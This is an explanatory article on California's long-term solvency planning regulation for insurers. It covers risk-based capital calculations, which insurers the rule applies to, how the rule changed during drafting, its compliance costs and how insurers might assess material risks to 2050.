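# California's requirement that insurers plan for AI, cyber and climate risks to their solvency

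## How California supervises insurers' ability to pay claims

California's Long-Term Solvency Planning Regulation requires insurers legally based in the state to document how technology, cyber threats, climate change and other long-term risks could affect their finances, with projections for 2030, 2040 and 2050. Ricardo Lara, the elected insurance commissioner, finalized it in autumn 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). In *Resilience is a global responsibility* (2026), his agency, the California Department of Insurance, called it the first such regulation in any US state.

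The planning rule adds to a much older system for checking solvency, which is an insurer's ability to pay all its claims and debts as they fall due. Insurers in California already measure their capital against a formula every year. The new rule makes sense mainly as a response to risks that this yearly check handles badly.

### Premiums, reserves, capital and reinsurance

Customers pay premiums at the start of a policy, and claims may follow within weeks, as with a kitchen fire, or after a decade, as with a lawsuit over a defective building. In the meantime, the insurer invests the money and records a liability, called a reserve, for claims it still has to pay and for the part of each premium that covers the rest of the policy period. Reserves are estimates, and an insurer that sets them too low appears financially stronger than it is.

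An insurer's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. Capital covers the losses when claims exceed estimates or investments lose value.

Insurers also buy their own insurance, called reinsurance. The reinsurer takes part of the insurer's premium and pays either an agreed share of the losses or the losses from a single catastrophe above an agreed amount. The policyholder's contract is still with the original insurer, which owes the full claim even if the reinsurer fails to pay. Catastrophe reinsurance usually lasts a year, so cover that is cheap today may be expensive or unavailable in 2040.

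A hypothetical property and liability insurer based in California collects $400 million a year nationwide in direct premium, which is premium from policies it sells itself, before it passes any to reinsurers. It has $900 million of assets and owes $600 million, most of it reserves, so its capital is $300 million. If those liabilities turned out to be 10% more than estimated, the extra $60 million would reduce its capital by a fifth before tax.

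### Supervision by the home state

The United States has no national insurance supervisor. The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 left insurance regulation largely to the states. An insurer needs a licence in each state where it sells. To avoid duplicate reviews of its finances, the state where it is legally based takes the lead, and the others mostly rely on that state's work.

The capital rules in the *California Insurance Code* treat domestic and foreign insurers differently. A "domestic" insurer is organized in California, while a "foreign" insurer is licensed there but has its legal home elsewhere, such as in Nevada. Domestic insurers must report their capital position by March 15 each year, while foreign insurers must report only if the commissioner asks in writing. If a foreign insurer's capital runs low and its home state has failed to require a recovery plan, California's commissioner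 can demand one. An insurer that then files no plan can be ordered to stop writing new business in California.

To rely on other states, California needs some assurance that they supervise insurers properly. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators write shared standards, provides it by accrediting state insurance departments. The NAIC fully reviews each department at least once every five years and does a lighter review in each year between, according to the California Department of Insurance's *2025 Annual Report of the Insurance Commissioner* (2026). California passed its last full review in early 2024. The Department's analysts completed 628 annual and 1,067 quarterly reviews of life and property-casualty insurers in 2025, and they take worrying cases to an internal Early Warning Team. The Department also periodically examines insurers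 on site.

### Risk-based capital, step by step

*Capital Adequacy*, by NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurers, describes risk-based capital (RBC) as a minimum amount of capital suited to a company's size and risk profile, with set points at which regulators act. The same dollar minimum for every company would be trivial for a large insurer and prohibitive for a small one.

The calculation starts with total adjusted capital, which the Insurance Code defines as the insurer's capital and surplus under regulatory accounting rules, plus any other items specified in the NAIC's instructions. The example insurer's total adjusted capital is $300 million.

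The second number, the authorized control level, comes from a formula that applies factors to amounts on the insurer's books, such as bonds, shares, money due from reinsurers, reserves and premiums, to produce a dollar charge for each. For a property-casualty insurer, the Code lists asset risk, credit risk, underwriting risk and other business risks. The Code allows an adjustment for covariance, the degree to which risks move together, because simply adding the charges would assume that all the risks cause losses at the same time. The NAIC's version squares most of the charges, adds the squares and takes the square root, then halves the total to reach the authorized control level.

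With only two charges, the arithmetic is easy to follow. Suppose the example insurer has a charge of $120 million for underwriting and $90 million for assets and credit:

√(120² + 90²) = 150, and 150 ÷ 2 = 75

Its authorized control level is $75 million. (The real formula has more charges and keeps some outside the square root.) Dividing $300 million by $75 million gives a ratio of 400%.

The Code attaches consequences to four levels, at 200%, 150%, 100% and 70% of the authorized control level.

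| Ratio | Example insurer's capital | Level breached | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150% to under 200% | $112.5 million to under $150 million | Company action | The insurer submits a recovery plan within 45 days |
| 100% to under 150% | $75 million to under $112.5 million | Regulatory action | The insurer submits a plan; the commissioner examines the company and orders corrections |
| 70% to under 100% | $52.5 million to under $75 million | Authorized control | The commissioner may take control of the company |
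| Under 70% | Under $52.5 million | Mandatory control | The commissioner must act to take control, with limited exceptions |

At the bottom level, the commissioner can wait up to 90 days if the insurer can reasonably be expected to recover in that time, and can let a property-casualty insurer that has stopped selling policies wind down under supervision. The recovery plan required at the top level must explain what went wrong, propose remedies and project results for the current year and at least four more. An insurer falls to the regulatory action level regardless of its capital ratio if it submits its plan late, or if it misses the filing date and doesn't both explain the failure satisfactorily and fix it promptly. The insurer can challenge the commissioner's main decisions at a hearing.

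The Code also treats a property-casualty insurer as having breached the company action level if its ratio is between 200% and 300% and it triggers a trend test. For the example insurer, 300% means $225 million. The NAIC's instructions define the test and have long set the trigger at a combined ratio above 120%, meaning that claims and expenses exceed premiums by more than a fifth. The measure comes from work by the American Academy of Actuaries in 2004. Its committee found that the life insurers' test, which follows the trend in the capital ratio, did little to identify property-casualty companies likely to fall below the company action level the next year, while a one-year combined ratio was a statistically significant predictor.

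A loss of $150 million, half the example insurer's capital, would reduce its ratio to exactly 200% if the authorized control level stayed the same. In practice, a smaller loss would bring the ratio to 200%, because a large loss also increases reserves and the amounts due from reinsurers, and both carry charges that raise the authorized control level. If that level rose to $90 million, the $150 million loss would leave a ratio of 167%.

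In six years of NAIC counts, only 1.01% to 1.39% of property-casualty insurers were at an action level each year, excluding risk retention groups (insurers owned by their policyholders). In five of those years, more of the affected companies were below the mandatory control level than at any higher level. This is somewhat at odds with the idea that the successive levels give early warning. But it may only mean that failed companies stay in the count for years while regulators wind them down. Yearly totals can't show which explanation is right.

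The ratio is also a poor guide to the relative safety of healthy insurers. The Insurance Code describes it as a regulatory tool and generally prohibits insurers and agents from advertising it. The commissioner must keep recovery plans confidential and may not use the capital reports to set insurance rates.

### What the formula measures poorly

Every charge in the risk-based capital formula starts with a number the insurer already reports. Under the NAIC's draft principles, future changes to the formula should also derive from values in the annual financial statement, according to Mondaq's *NAIC Proposes New Guidelines for Future RBC Rule Changes*. Reported figures are a good basis because regulators can check them and companies cannot easily dispute them. But a new risk has no charge of its own until somebody has defined it, collected data on it and agreed on a factor. If an insurer prices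 most of its policies with one AI system and the system is wrong, the only charge that might cover the error is a general add-on for operational failures.

The formula can take years to include a new risk, as it did with wildfire. It already had charges for hurricanes and earthquakes when the Camp Fire destroyed the town of Paradise in November 2018, but an NAIC committee formally added wildfire to the catastrophe charge only in spring 2026, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams's *NAIC 2026 Spring Meeting Summary* (2026). Wildfire is an easy case because maps, claims records and commercial models are available. An NAIC task force hopes to identify emerging risks sooner, according to J.P. Morgan's *NAIC 2025 Fall National Meeting*, but its planned review of gaps will start with the life insurers' formula.

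These requirements can miss risks that grow slowly. The ratio describes a company on a single day, December 31, and even a company in trouble need only project about five years ahead. Most property policies last a year, so an insurer can raise its price or leave well before a riskier coastline floods. This makes the short horizon defensible for one company selling annual policies, but less so for a company holding bonds that mature in 2050 or facing liability claims that surface long after the policy has ended. It also does nothing for homeowners if every insurer leaves at once. The consumer group Public Citizen raised a related concern in its *California Department of Insurance Long-Term Solvency Planning Proposal Response* (2025) that companies' existing risk management may not adequately capture risks that grow over so long a period.

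The square root in the formula reduces the total charge to reflect the chance that underwriting losses and investment losses will occur separately. But a single wildfire season could both produce claims and cut the value of bonds issued by the towns that burned. If the two charges were perfectly correlated, the example insurer's total would be $210 million instead of $150 million, and its authorized control level would be $105 million. Its ratio would fall from 400% to 286%, within the range of the trend test, even though its capital had not changed. Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption, but the example shows how much an insurer's ratio can depend on the two kinds of losses not occurring together.

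### The duty to hold more than the minimum

California's Legislature acknowledged these limits when it enacted the capital rules in 1996. Section 739.2(d) of the Insurance Code provides that insurers "shall seek to maintain capital above the RBC levels required by this article", on the ground that extra capital helps against risks "not accounted for or only partially measured by" the formula. But the section sets no target for this extra capital and no way to check whether an insurer is seeking to maintain it.

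The October 2025 draft of the planning rule, the California Department of Insurance's *Long-Term Solvency Planning* (2025), would have insurers assemble their analysis of long-term capital needs "as a means of documenting their efforts" under section 739.2(d) and make it available to examiners. The draft sets no new capital minimum and does not change the risk-based capital (RBC) formula. The Department's *Invitation to Prenotice Public Discussion on Long-Term Solvency Planning* (2025) states that the purpose is to clarify what information on emerging risks the Department will consider in future examinations. Insurance Commissioner Lara released revised text in June 2026, so the final wording may differ from the October version.

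The draft cites as its legal authority section 739.9, under which the commissioner "may adopt reasonable rules necessary for the implementation of this article". Whether projections to 2050 are "necessary" to carry out one sentence about extra capital is debatable. A critic could point out that the Legislature spelled out filing dates and the contents of recovery plans elsewhere in the article but set no paperwork requirements for this duty. The Department could reply that an insurer can hardly seek capital against a risk it has never examined. That reply seems stronger than the criticism while the rule demands only documents, but it would be harder to defend if a commissioner used the same power to demand a specific amount of capital.

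A rule that rests on a commissioner's power is also easier to undo than a statute. Lara's successor, Jane Kim, plans to review his insurance reforms (Jergler, 2026, *Incoming California Commissioner Kim to Review Lara's Insurance Reforms*).

### The insurer's own assessment

California already has one requirement that goes beyond the formula, the Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA). The ORSA article of California Legislative Information's *California Insurance Code* defines it as an insurer's confidential internal review of the material risks in its current business plan and of whether its capital is sufficient to support them. The insurer, or the group it belongs to, must carry out the review at least once a year, and again whenever its risks change significantly.

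The NAIC treats the ORSA as part of a company's wider risk management. Under the NAIC's guidance manual, the insurer's summary for regulators should describe how it manages risk, assess its exposures in normal and stressed conditions, and compare its capital with those exposures, both now and over the period of its business plan. The commissioner can request the summary once a year, and the chief risk officer or an equivalent executive must sign it. Unlike the RBC formula, an ORSA can cover any risk the company considers material, including one with no line in the accounts, but it usually looks ahead only over the period of the business plan, which is a few years for most companies.

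Many insurers never have to write an ORSA. The Insurance Code exempts a company with less than $500 million in annual premium if its group also has less than $1 billion, counting both direct premium and reinsurance taken on from unrelated insurers. The commissioner can override the exemption in unusual circumstances or when a company is in trouble. The example insurer, with $400 million of direct premium, would be exempt if it belongs to no group and takes on little reinsurance from others. The planning rule's fuller requirements begin at $50 million, so this insurer could have to make projections to 2050 without ever having written an ORSA.

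## Which insurers must comply, and from when

An insurer's obligations under the planning rule depend on its legal home and how much direct premium it writes in a year, not on where its customers live.

### The coverage test

The rule applies only to domestic insurers. A company organized in another state has no duties under it, however many Californians it insures.

A domestic insurer's duties depend on whether its direct premium exceeds $50 million a year, counted nationwide and across all lines of insurance, according to the Department's notice of proposed action in the *California Regulatory Notice Register* (June 12, 2026). The only duty of an insurer at or below that amount is to keep a portfolio of the risk mitigation technologies its policyholders use, such as fire-resistant roofs or leak sensors, with any analysis it has done of how well they work.

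An insurer above the threshold must also write a materiality assessment of which emerging risks could seriously affect its underwriting, investments or operations. For the risks it judges material, it must produce a plan with projections for 2030, 2040 and 2050, stress tests of climate scenarios, and long-term investment targets. The plan must also describe how the company will develop insurance products for new technologies and build expertise in climate and technology risk.

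The first year that counts is 2026. If an insurer stays at or below $50 million that year but exceeds it in a later year, the fuller duties apply from then.

Premium passed to reinsurers still counts toward the threshold, so a company that sells $60 million of policies and passes on $45 million of the premium is still above it. A company that only reinsures other insurers writes no direct premium, so it would have only the portfolio duty even if it carried billions of dollars of catastrophe risk. The threshold also appears to apply to each company separately, while the ORSA exemption takes the whole group into account. Three sister companies in California with $40 million of premium each would all fall below the threshold, although together they write $120 million.

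An insurer that wrote $20 million in farm and home premiums in 2026 would need only the portfolio. Under the Department's first draft, the *Workshop Text of Regulation Long-Term Solvency Planning* (2025), the portfolio covers data "in its possession", so the insurer would not have to survey its customers' roofs. If its premiums passed $50 million in 2029, it would have to start on the assessment and the plan. The June notice gives no separate deadline for insurers that pass the threshold later.

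The example insurer from the previous section, with $400 million of direct premium, is far above the threshold and must comply with all of the rule. That would be true even if only $30 million of its premium came from California.

For example, a national insurer organized in Illinois that writes $10 billion in premiums a year, $2 billion of it in California, does not have to comply. If it owns a separate company organized in California that writes $60 million, that subsidiary must comply in full.

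Neighbors on a fire-prone street can therefore hold policies from insurers with very different duties. This difference follows from home-state supervision, and it limits how much the rule can help California customers. The Department expects the rule's benefits to include a lower risk of insurers leaving the market and fewer sudden price increases, but an out-of-state insurer can leave or raise prices suddenly without having made a plan.

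The Department counts 106 affected insurers in the June notice. It does not say how many of them exceed $50 million or what share of the California market they hold. As a rough indication of scale, 106 is about a sixth of the number of annual reviews the Department's analysts completed in 2025, but the affected insurers' share of premium could be quite different.

### From the October draft to the final rule

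The California Department of Insurance released its draft on October 28, 2025, and held an online workshop on November 14. In the workshop invitation, the Department warned that comments made there would not be part of the formal record and that it did not have to answer them, so anyone who wanted a reply had to comment again later.

Formal rulemaking began on June 12, 2026, with the notice and a new version of the text. The written comment period closed on July 28, the day scheduled for an online hearing. On November 2, Insurance Journal reported that Commissioner Lara had finalized the rule.

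Several things changed between the October draft and the proposal that the Department described in June.

| Subject | October 2025 draft | June 2026 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the records | None | January 1, 2028 |
| Year for the premium test | The previous calendar year | 2026 first, then any later year |
| Investment targets | Technology risks and physical climate risks | Physical climate risks and transition risks |
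| Stress tests | Climate risk scenarios | Climate risk and transition risk scenarios |
| Other risks likely to grow more volatile over 20 years | Risks only | Risks and opportunities |
| Premium threshold | Over $50 million | Over $50 million |
| Projection years | 2030, 2040 and 2050 | 2030, 2040 and 2050 |

The deadline matters most to insurers, since the October draft didn't set one. The June notice also includes investment targets for transition risk, the losses an insurer could suffer as the economy moves away from fossil fuels. Two consumer advocates, Public Citizen and the Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund, had asked the Department to require these targets in November 2025. But the notice no longer mentions targets for technology risks. That looks like a step back for a rule that the Department promotes partly as a response to AI, although the notice is only a summary and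 the regulation itself may be broader.

The same caution applies to the portfolio, which the notice describes without the words "in its possession". If the Department really removed that limit, even the smallest insurers might have to collect data that they don't have today.

The advocates did not get most of what they wanted. They had asked for annual public reports and for projections 5, 10, 20 and 30 years ahead, so that the dates would not become outdated. The June proposal kept the fixed years and left the material inside the confidential examination process. By July the two groups had grown to eleven, and former insurance commissioner Dave Jones had joined them. In their second letter, Public Citizen's *Response to REG-2025-00025 Documenting Long-term Solvency Planning and Capital Needs Analyses* (2026), they objected that the targets still covered only investments and that insurers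 still had too much freedom to decide which risks were material. Flesch (2026), in *Calif. Insurer Solvency Rule Critical But Limited, Pros Say*, reported that some industry experts also thought the updated proposal fell short.

Any changes to the text after July had to be sufficiently related to the original proposal, and the Department had to make them public for at least 15 days before adopting them. According to Insurance Journal, the final rule has the same $50 million threshold and covers the same broad subjects, but the article gives no deadline. The deadline in the June proposal was January 1, 2028, and insurers should check that date against the final text before scheduling work around it.

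The Department's claim that no other US state has such a rule seems fair if "rule" means a binding regulation that requires projections to 2050. In 2021, New York's Department of Financial Services asked insurers based there to manage climate risk and use scenario analysis, but it did so through guidance rather than regulation. California's Department also found no comparable federal rule.

In its June press release, the California Department of Insurance credited the experience that regulators in France, Britain, the Netherlands, Canada and Singapore have had testing insurers against future scenarios. In its October 2025 announcement, reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Expect the unexpected*, the department said the international guidance behind the proposal had already informed regulations in Europe.

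### Whether the text mentions artificial intelligence

Under "emerging issues related to technology and innovation", the October 2025 draft lists the growth of large datasets and data processing, data quality and data security, and cyber security. The draft does not use the words "artificial intelligence".

Descriptions of the rule have nonetheless included AI from early on. Three weeks after the Department released a draft that did not use the term, *California proposes greater 'solvency' oversight of insurers; industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) listed the use of AI among the subjects on which insurers would have to provide information. The Department's June 2026 press release has "misuse of artificial intelligence" in its subtitle and says the regulation will address AI, data quality and large datasets.

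It is still unclear whether the final regulation mentions AI by name. The June notice shortens the technology item to "technology and innovation", leaving out both AI and cyber security, so their absence there doesn't show that the regulation omits them. Insurance Journal mentions AI in the opening sentence of its report on the final rule, but this is weak evidence about the wording, because the press described the rule in the same terms when the draft did not contain the words.

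The answer may not matter much in practice. The October draft introduces its list of technology issues with the word "including", so the listed items are only examples. The draft also has a catch-all category for risks likely to become more volatile over 20 years, such as those from "anticipated changes in technology" and litigation. An insurer that uses AI to price most of its policies would struggle to persuade an examiner that this use is neither a technology issue nor a risk in the catch-all category.

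The wording would matter more for a company that uses little AI. If the regulation lists AI by name, every insurer above $50 million must address it in the materiality assessment, even if only to explain why the risk is small. Otherwise, a company could leave AI out, and an examiner would have to argue that it belonged there. For an insurer preparing its file now, including an unnecessary page on AI would do less harm than omitting a required one.

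### Approval and effective date

"Finalized" can refer to more than one step. After a California agency adopts a regulation, it normally sends the text to the state's Office of Administrative Law, which checks whether the agency had the authority to make the rule and followed the required procedure. If the office approves the regulation, it files the text with the Secretary of State. When the Department put its catastrophe modeling rule into force two years earlier, *In a California "first," Commissioner Lara announces enforcement of regulation* (California Department of Insurance, 2024) described that filing as the official end of the process.

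Commissioner Lara finalized the planning rule on or before November 2, 2026, the date of Insurance Journal's report. The report doesn't give the exact day or mention approval by the Office of Administrative Law. The headline of the California Department of Insurance's announcement, *California sets global standard for insurance resilience*, also uses the word "finalizes".

A California regulation filed between September 1 and November 30 takes effect on January 1 by default. The planning rule is not on the California Office of Administrative Law's list of regulations filed in that period, *Regulations Effective January 1, 2027*, possibly because the office had not approved it by the end of November. The office has 30 working days to review a rule, so one that arrived in late October could still have been under review in early December.

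But the rule could also have been approved with a different effective date, because an agency can ask for a regulation to take effect as soon as the office files it. The California Air Resources Board's regulation on corporate climate reporting was approved on October 12 and took effect the same day, according to WilmerHale's *Climate Disclosure Update* (2026), and it is also missing from the January list. The California Department of Insurance's *Notice of New Regulation Effective August 11, 2026* (2026) shows that the Department had used the same route in the summer for a rule on public participation in its proceedings.

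The list therefore makes an effective date of January 1, 2027 unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the rule will be approved. If the office files the rule between December and the end of February, it will take effect by default on April 1, 2027. By then Lara's successor, Jane Kim, will be in office.

A few months' difference in the start date should matter little to insurers. Even an April 2027 start would give them nine months before the proposed deadline of January 1, 2028.

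Insurers must assemble the records by the deadline but do not have to file them then. They must show them to examiners at their next financial examination, which for some will be years later. The Department completes about 28 examinations a year. If each one covered a single company, it would need almost four years to examine all 106, so some insurers might not show anyone their projections for 2030 until 2031. For these companies, the duty to keep the materiality assessment current will matter more than the deadline.

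### Compliance costs and the objection on behalf of small insurers

In the June notice, the Department puts the total direct cost to insurers at $151,000, an average of $1,422 for each of the 106 companies. It expects the state's economy to lose $281,000 of output and slightly less than one job. (The notice also contains an initial determination that the rule "may have a significant, statewide adverse economic impact" on business, which is hard to reconcile with those numbers.)

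The Department estimates that its own extra work will take 846 staff hours a year and cost $81,000 annually, or $243,000 over three years. Those figures make the estimate for insurers look too low, because it implies that an average company can prepare its material in about half the time state staff will need to review it. Spread over 28 examinations, 846 hours is about 30 hours each, and the cost is about $96 an hour. At that rate, the $1,422 estimated for an average insurer would pay for about 15 hours.

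Some of the gap arises because the average includes small insurers that need only a portfolio. If half the companies were below $50 million and had no costs, the other half would average about $2,850, or 30 hours. That is still very little for a materiality assessment, projections for three years, climate stress tests and a set of investment targets, and would be realistic only for a company that had already done nearly all of the analysis for other purposes. Many large insurers may have done so, but a company with $60 million of premium probably hasn't.

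The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, a trade group, objected to the $50 million threshold before the November 2025 workshop led to a formal proposal. In a comment letter reported by Hilton, Mark Sektnan, one of its vice presidents, called the threshold "much lower" than those for the ORSA and the NAIC's climate survey. He expected that many smaller insurers would have to develop long-term models or hire experts, at a cost likely to exceed the benefits.

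The planning rule's threshold is $50 million, a tenth of the ORSA's $500 million limit for a single company. It is half the threshold for the NAIC's climate survey, an annual questionnaire that California and other participating states require. The survey has long applied to insurers with at least $100 million of nationwide direct premium. Unlike the planning rule, it also covers out-of-state insurers licensed in a participating state.

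The objection is strongest for domestic insurers that write between $50 million and $100 million in premiums. One that isn't part of a large group may never have had to produce either document, and it would start with one of the most demanding exercises in US insurance regulation. Projecting the effects of climate risk to 2050 is also much harder than answering a questionnaire about it.

The Department did not have to answer Sektnan's letter, because it was a comment on the workshop draft. In June, the Department kept the threshold at $50 million. It partly answered the letter in the notice, by estimating that costs would be low and stating that it had considered alternatives that would reduce the burden on business. It also invited proposals for exemptions or simpler requirements. If the association repeated its objection by July 28, state law requires the Department to respond in its final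 statement of reasons, which explains the finished rule.

The Department's economic analysis includes no separate estimate of the effect on small insurers. The Department did not have to make one, because California law excludes insurance companies from its definition of a small business.

The association could still be wrong about the balance of costs and benefits even if the Department has badly underestimated the cost. If the true figure were 50 times the official average, an insurer would pay about $71,000, which is 0.12% of a year's premium for a company that collects $60 million. Staff time may be the harder limit, because a company that size might employ only a few people who can build a financial model, and they already estimate reserves and set prices.

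## Assembling the records and deciding which risks are material

Every domestic insurer must gather what it knows about the devices and building features that reduce its customers' losses. An insurer with more than $50 million in direct premium must also decide which long-term risks could seriously harm it, and the rest of its planning depends on that decision.

### The portfolio of risk mitigation technologies

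The planning rule calls these devices and features "risk mitigation technologies", a term the California Department of Insurance left undefined in its October 2025 draft. In its June 2026 press release, the department described mitigation as protecting people from natural catastrophes such as wildfires and floods, which would cover a fire-resistant roof but arguably not a sensor that detects a leaking pipe. The draft contains no such limit, so a broad reading is safer. On that reading, a car insurer would include automatic braking, and an insurer that sells cyber cover would include the login protections its customers use.

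Most insurers probably keep this data in several places, such as applications, inspection reports and claims files. Home insurers are further along with wildfire data. State regulations already require them to give discounts for protecting a property, as Public Citizen pointed out in its July 2026 letter, and they can't easily apply a discount without recording what the customer did to earn it.

The draft prescribes no format, but a useful portfolio would show which policies have each technology and how the insurer knows. A homeowner's statement on a ten-year-old application is weaker evidence than last year's inspection, but an examiner can't tell them apart if the file says only "fire-resistant roof: yes".

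The portfolio must also contain any analysis the insurer has done of how well the technologies have worked and how it expects them to work in the long term. Suppose the example insurer covers 50,000 homes, of which 10,000 have leak sensors. In one year, the homes with sensors produce 80 water damage claims (0.8%), and the other 40,000 produce 600 (1.5%). If the sensors caused the whole difference, they prevented 70 claims, which at $15,000 each would have cost about $1 million. But people who buy sensors may live in newer houses or take better care of their plumbing. If the insurer compared only houses of similar age and the gap shrank to 0.3 percentage points, the saving would be 30 claims, or $450,000.

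Future performance is harder to estimate because a sensor's battery may die, and a fire-resistant roof may not save a home if the house next door burns. The draft also calls for analysis of "technologies or strategies", although its data requirement mentions only technologies. Clearing brush around homes is more a strategy than a technology, but an insurer that has studied its effect should probably include the study.

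The Department's June notice, in the California Office of Administrative Law's *California Regulatory Notice Register* (2026), lists a better understanding of how effective the technologies are relative to each other as an expected benefit of the rule. That will be difficult if every insurer measures effectiveness differently. One company might report a 30% reduction in fire claims for roofs that its inspectors have seen, while another reports the same reduction for roofs that customers described on a form.

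### Whether insurers must produce new analysis

The October draft limits the portfolio to data in the insurer's possession and analyses it "has undertaken". An insurer that has never asked its customers about leak sensors could therefore comply with an almost empty portfolio, and one that holds years of sensor data but has never studied it would not have to begin studying it.

The draft doesn't define possession. If a sensor manufacturer stores the readings and sends the insurer only a yearly list of active devices, the insurer clearly possesses the list, but it is less clear whether it possesses the readings, even if it could get them by asking. The same question arises with data that an agent or sister company holds.

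A similar phrase in the requirements for larger insurers, on climate stress tests, is easier to misread. These tests calculate what a severe but plausible scenario would do to an insurer's finances. The draft asks for the results, "including any of the following in the insurer's possession", and then lists supporting material such as the insurer's reasons for choosing its scenarios, its view of its own resilience, and any analysis of how far a catastrophe could damage its investments.

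The phrase is most naturally read as limiting only the supporting material. The insurer would still have to run the stress tests and make the projections, even if it had never done either before. Otherwise, the requirement would be optional for the companies that had prepared least. But the wording is loose enough that Public Citizen asked the Department in November 2025 to delete the phrase to avoid ambiguity.

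Even on that reading, the phrase favors insurers that keep few records. A company must show examiners any memo it wrote explaining why it chose a mild wildfire scenario, but has nothing to show if it never wrote one. An examiner could still object, because the draft separately requires insurers to document their analyses of material risks.

It is unclear whether the final rule kept either limit. According to the California Office of Administrative Law's register, the Department's June summary dropped "in its possession" from the portfolio but still referred to analyses that insurers "have undertaken", which suggests that insurers still don't have to study how well the technologies work. The summary mentions no such limit on the stress test records. Public Citizen's July letter doesn't repeat the request to delete "in its possession", perhaps because the Department had already deleted it,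 though the group may just have dropped a minor point.

Insurers should check the final text for both phrases. Meanwhile, they would be prudent to note in the portfolio which technologies they have no data on, and to record why they chose each stress test scenario.

### The four groups of risk

Under the October draft, the materiality assessment must document the risks and opportunities that could "reasonably be expected" to affect an insurer's underwriting, investments or operations. Underwriting covers the policies an insurer sells and the claims they produce, investments are the assets it holds to pay those claims, and operations include its staff and computers. Insurance Journal described the final rule as covering the same three areas.

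Within them, the draft requires insurers to address four groups of risk. (Public Citizen's July letter places all the categories in section (c)(1)(A), which in October contained only technology risks, so the Department has probably renumbered the text.)

Technology and data risks can arise from everyday failures. An insurer might underprice thousands of policies because its property database is wrong, or be unable to pay claims for a week after a cyberattack. It could also lose money on bonds issued by a company that suffers a data breach. Losses from the insurer's own use of AI also belong in this group.

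The draft divides physical climate risks into acute and chronic ones. Acute risks involve changes in extreme weather, such as more severe storms. Chronic risks grow slowly and become more pronounced 10 to 25 years from now. Its examples of chronic risks include sea-level rise, changes in water availability and falling farmland productivity. A water shortage may never produce a large insurance claim, but it could force farms to close and stop buying insurance, and an insurer that has lent against farmland could lose money on the loans.

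In the draft, transition risks include future government actions and the changes in people's behavior as the economy relies less on technologies that emit greenhouse gases. An insurer that specializes in gas stations could lose many of its customers. Another might hold the bonds of an oil refinery that closes before they mature. The June notice refers instead to reduced reliance on "lower-greenhouse-gas emitting technologies", which reverses the meaning and is presumably a slip.

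The remaining group is the catch-all for risks likely to become more volatile over 20 years. Volatility usually means how much results vary from year to year, not how high they are on average. If repair costs rise by a steady 5% a year, an insurer can build the increase into its prices. But if huge jury awards become more common while most awards stay modest, past averages become a poor guide to future losses. On a strict reading, the group would include the jury awards but not the repair costs. It is unclear whether the words "that could disrupt access to capital", which end the draft's examples, narrow the whole group. The June notice omits them.

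Some risks fit more than one group, and the choice of group can affect what the insurer must do next. For example, battery fires in electric cars could be a technology risk or a transition risk. The June notice requires stress tests and investment targets for transition risks but mentions neither for technology risks. An insurer that is unsure should use the group with the heavier requirements and note the overlap, because an examiner might otherwise suspect it of choosing the easier one.

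Electric cars could also bring an insurer new customers. It is better to record this opportunity separately, because subtracting the hoped-for profit from the possible loss would make the risk look smaller than it is.

### Choosing what counts as material

The October draft sets no dollar amount or percentage above which a risk is material. It requires the assessment to document risks that could "reasonably be expected" to affect the insurer, a test an outsider can apply. But the fuller plan, with its projections to 2050, covers only the risks that "the insurer determines" to be material. An insurer therefore has a lot of freedom to decide how many of its risks need a plan, and an examiner can evaluate those decisions only if the insurer explains them.

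An insurer can list possible risks in each group and identify which lines in its accounts each one would change, such as claims, bond values or staff costs. If nobody can connect a risk to any line, the description is probably too vague. The insurer then estimates the size and likelihood of the loss, compares them with a cut-off, and records its decision, with reasons for any risk it leaves out.

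The example insurer has $300 million of capital. It might call a risk material if, in any year up to 2050, there is at least a 1 in 200 chance of a single event, or one year of a slower change, costing it $15 million (5% of that capital) or more. The 5% threshold is a judgment, but the 1 in 200 is the standard the European Union bases insurers' capital requirements on.

Multiplying the size of a loss by its likelihood is a poor way to rank risks because it understates the danger of rare, large losses. A 2% chance of losing $50 million costs an average of $1 million a year, less than many routine expenses. But a company can absorb routine expenses every year, while a sudden $50 million loss would use up a sixth of this insurer's capital.

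Here is how the example insurer might complete its entry for one such risk, using invented figures:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | A wildfire destroys many of the insurer's homes in one foothill county |
| Group | Physical climate risk, acute |
| Underwriting | The insurer covers 2,000 homes there that would cost $1.2 billion to rebuild. Losing a tenth would cost $120 million, and reinsurance would pay everything above $40 million |
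| Investments | Bonds of local governments and a local utility, worth $30 million, lose a fifth of their value: $6 million |
| Operations | Temporary claims staff and offices: $4 million |
| Total loss before tax | $50 million with reinsurance (17% of capital); $130 million without it (43%) |
| Likelihood | 2% a year now, possibly 4% by 2050 |
| Decision | Material |
| Main uncertainty | Whether affordable reinsurance will still be available in 2040 |
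| Next review | In a year, or sooner if the reinsurance changes |

The bond losses and the extra staff costs would each fall far below the $15 million cut-off if the insurer listed them as separate risks. They belong in this entry because the same fire would cause them. An insurer that assesses its investments and its policies in separate departments could easily miss the connection.

The entry gives the loss with and without reinsurance because catastrophe cover usually lasts only a year. With reinsurance, the insurer's capital ratio would fall from 400% to 333%, assuming its authorized control level stayed the same. Without it, the ratio would fall to 227%, and the $120 million of claims, equal to 30% of a year's premium, could push the combined ratio above 120%. That would trigger the trend test, and the insurer would have to submit a recovery plan.

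An annual likelihood can make a long-term risk look remote. If the chance of the fire stayed at 2% a year, the chance of at least one such fire in the 24 years from 2027 to 2050 would be 1 − 0.98²⁴, or about 38%. At 4% a year, it would be about 62%.

For slow changes, the insurer also has to decide whether to assume that it will respond to them. Suppose its policies on coastal warehouses could cost it $4 million in a bad year now, but $25 million in 2050 if it still covers the same buildings. It could argue that the risk is immaterial because it would stop renewing the policies long before then. In the letter that Hilton reported, Mark Sektnan of the American Property Casualty Insurance Association argued that insurers can't model future management actions "when there are so many unknowns".

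But if future decisions are hard to predict, an insurer shouldn't rely on them to dismiss a risk. It would be better to judge materiality as if the company did nothing, then record the planned exit as its response, along with the premium it would give up. Otherwise, it could exclude almost any slow risk by assuming that a future manager will deal with it.

An insurer can usually explain an exclusion in a sentence or two. The example insurer could write that it left out farmland productivity because it sells no crop insurance and holds no farm loans, and that it will reconsider if either changes. If it also records the date and who made the decision, an examiner in 2031 can check whether the reason still applies.

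### Reusing the ORSA and the climate survey

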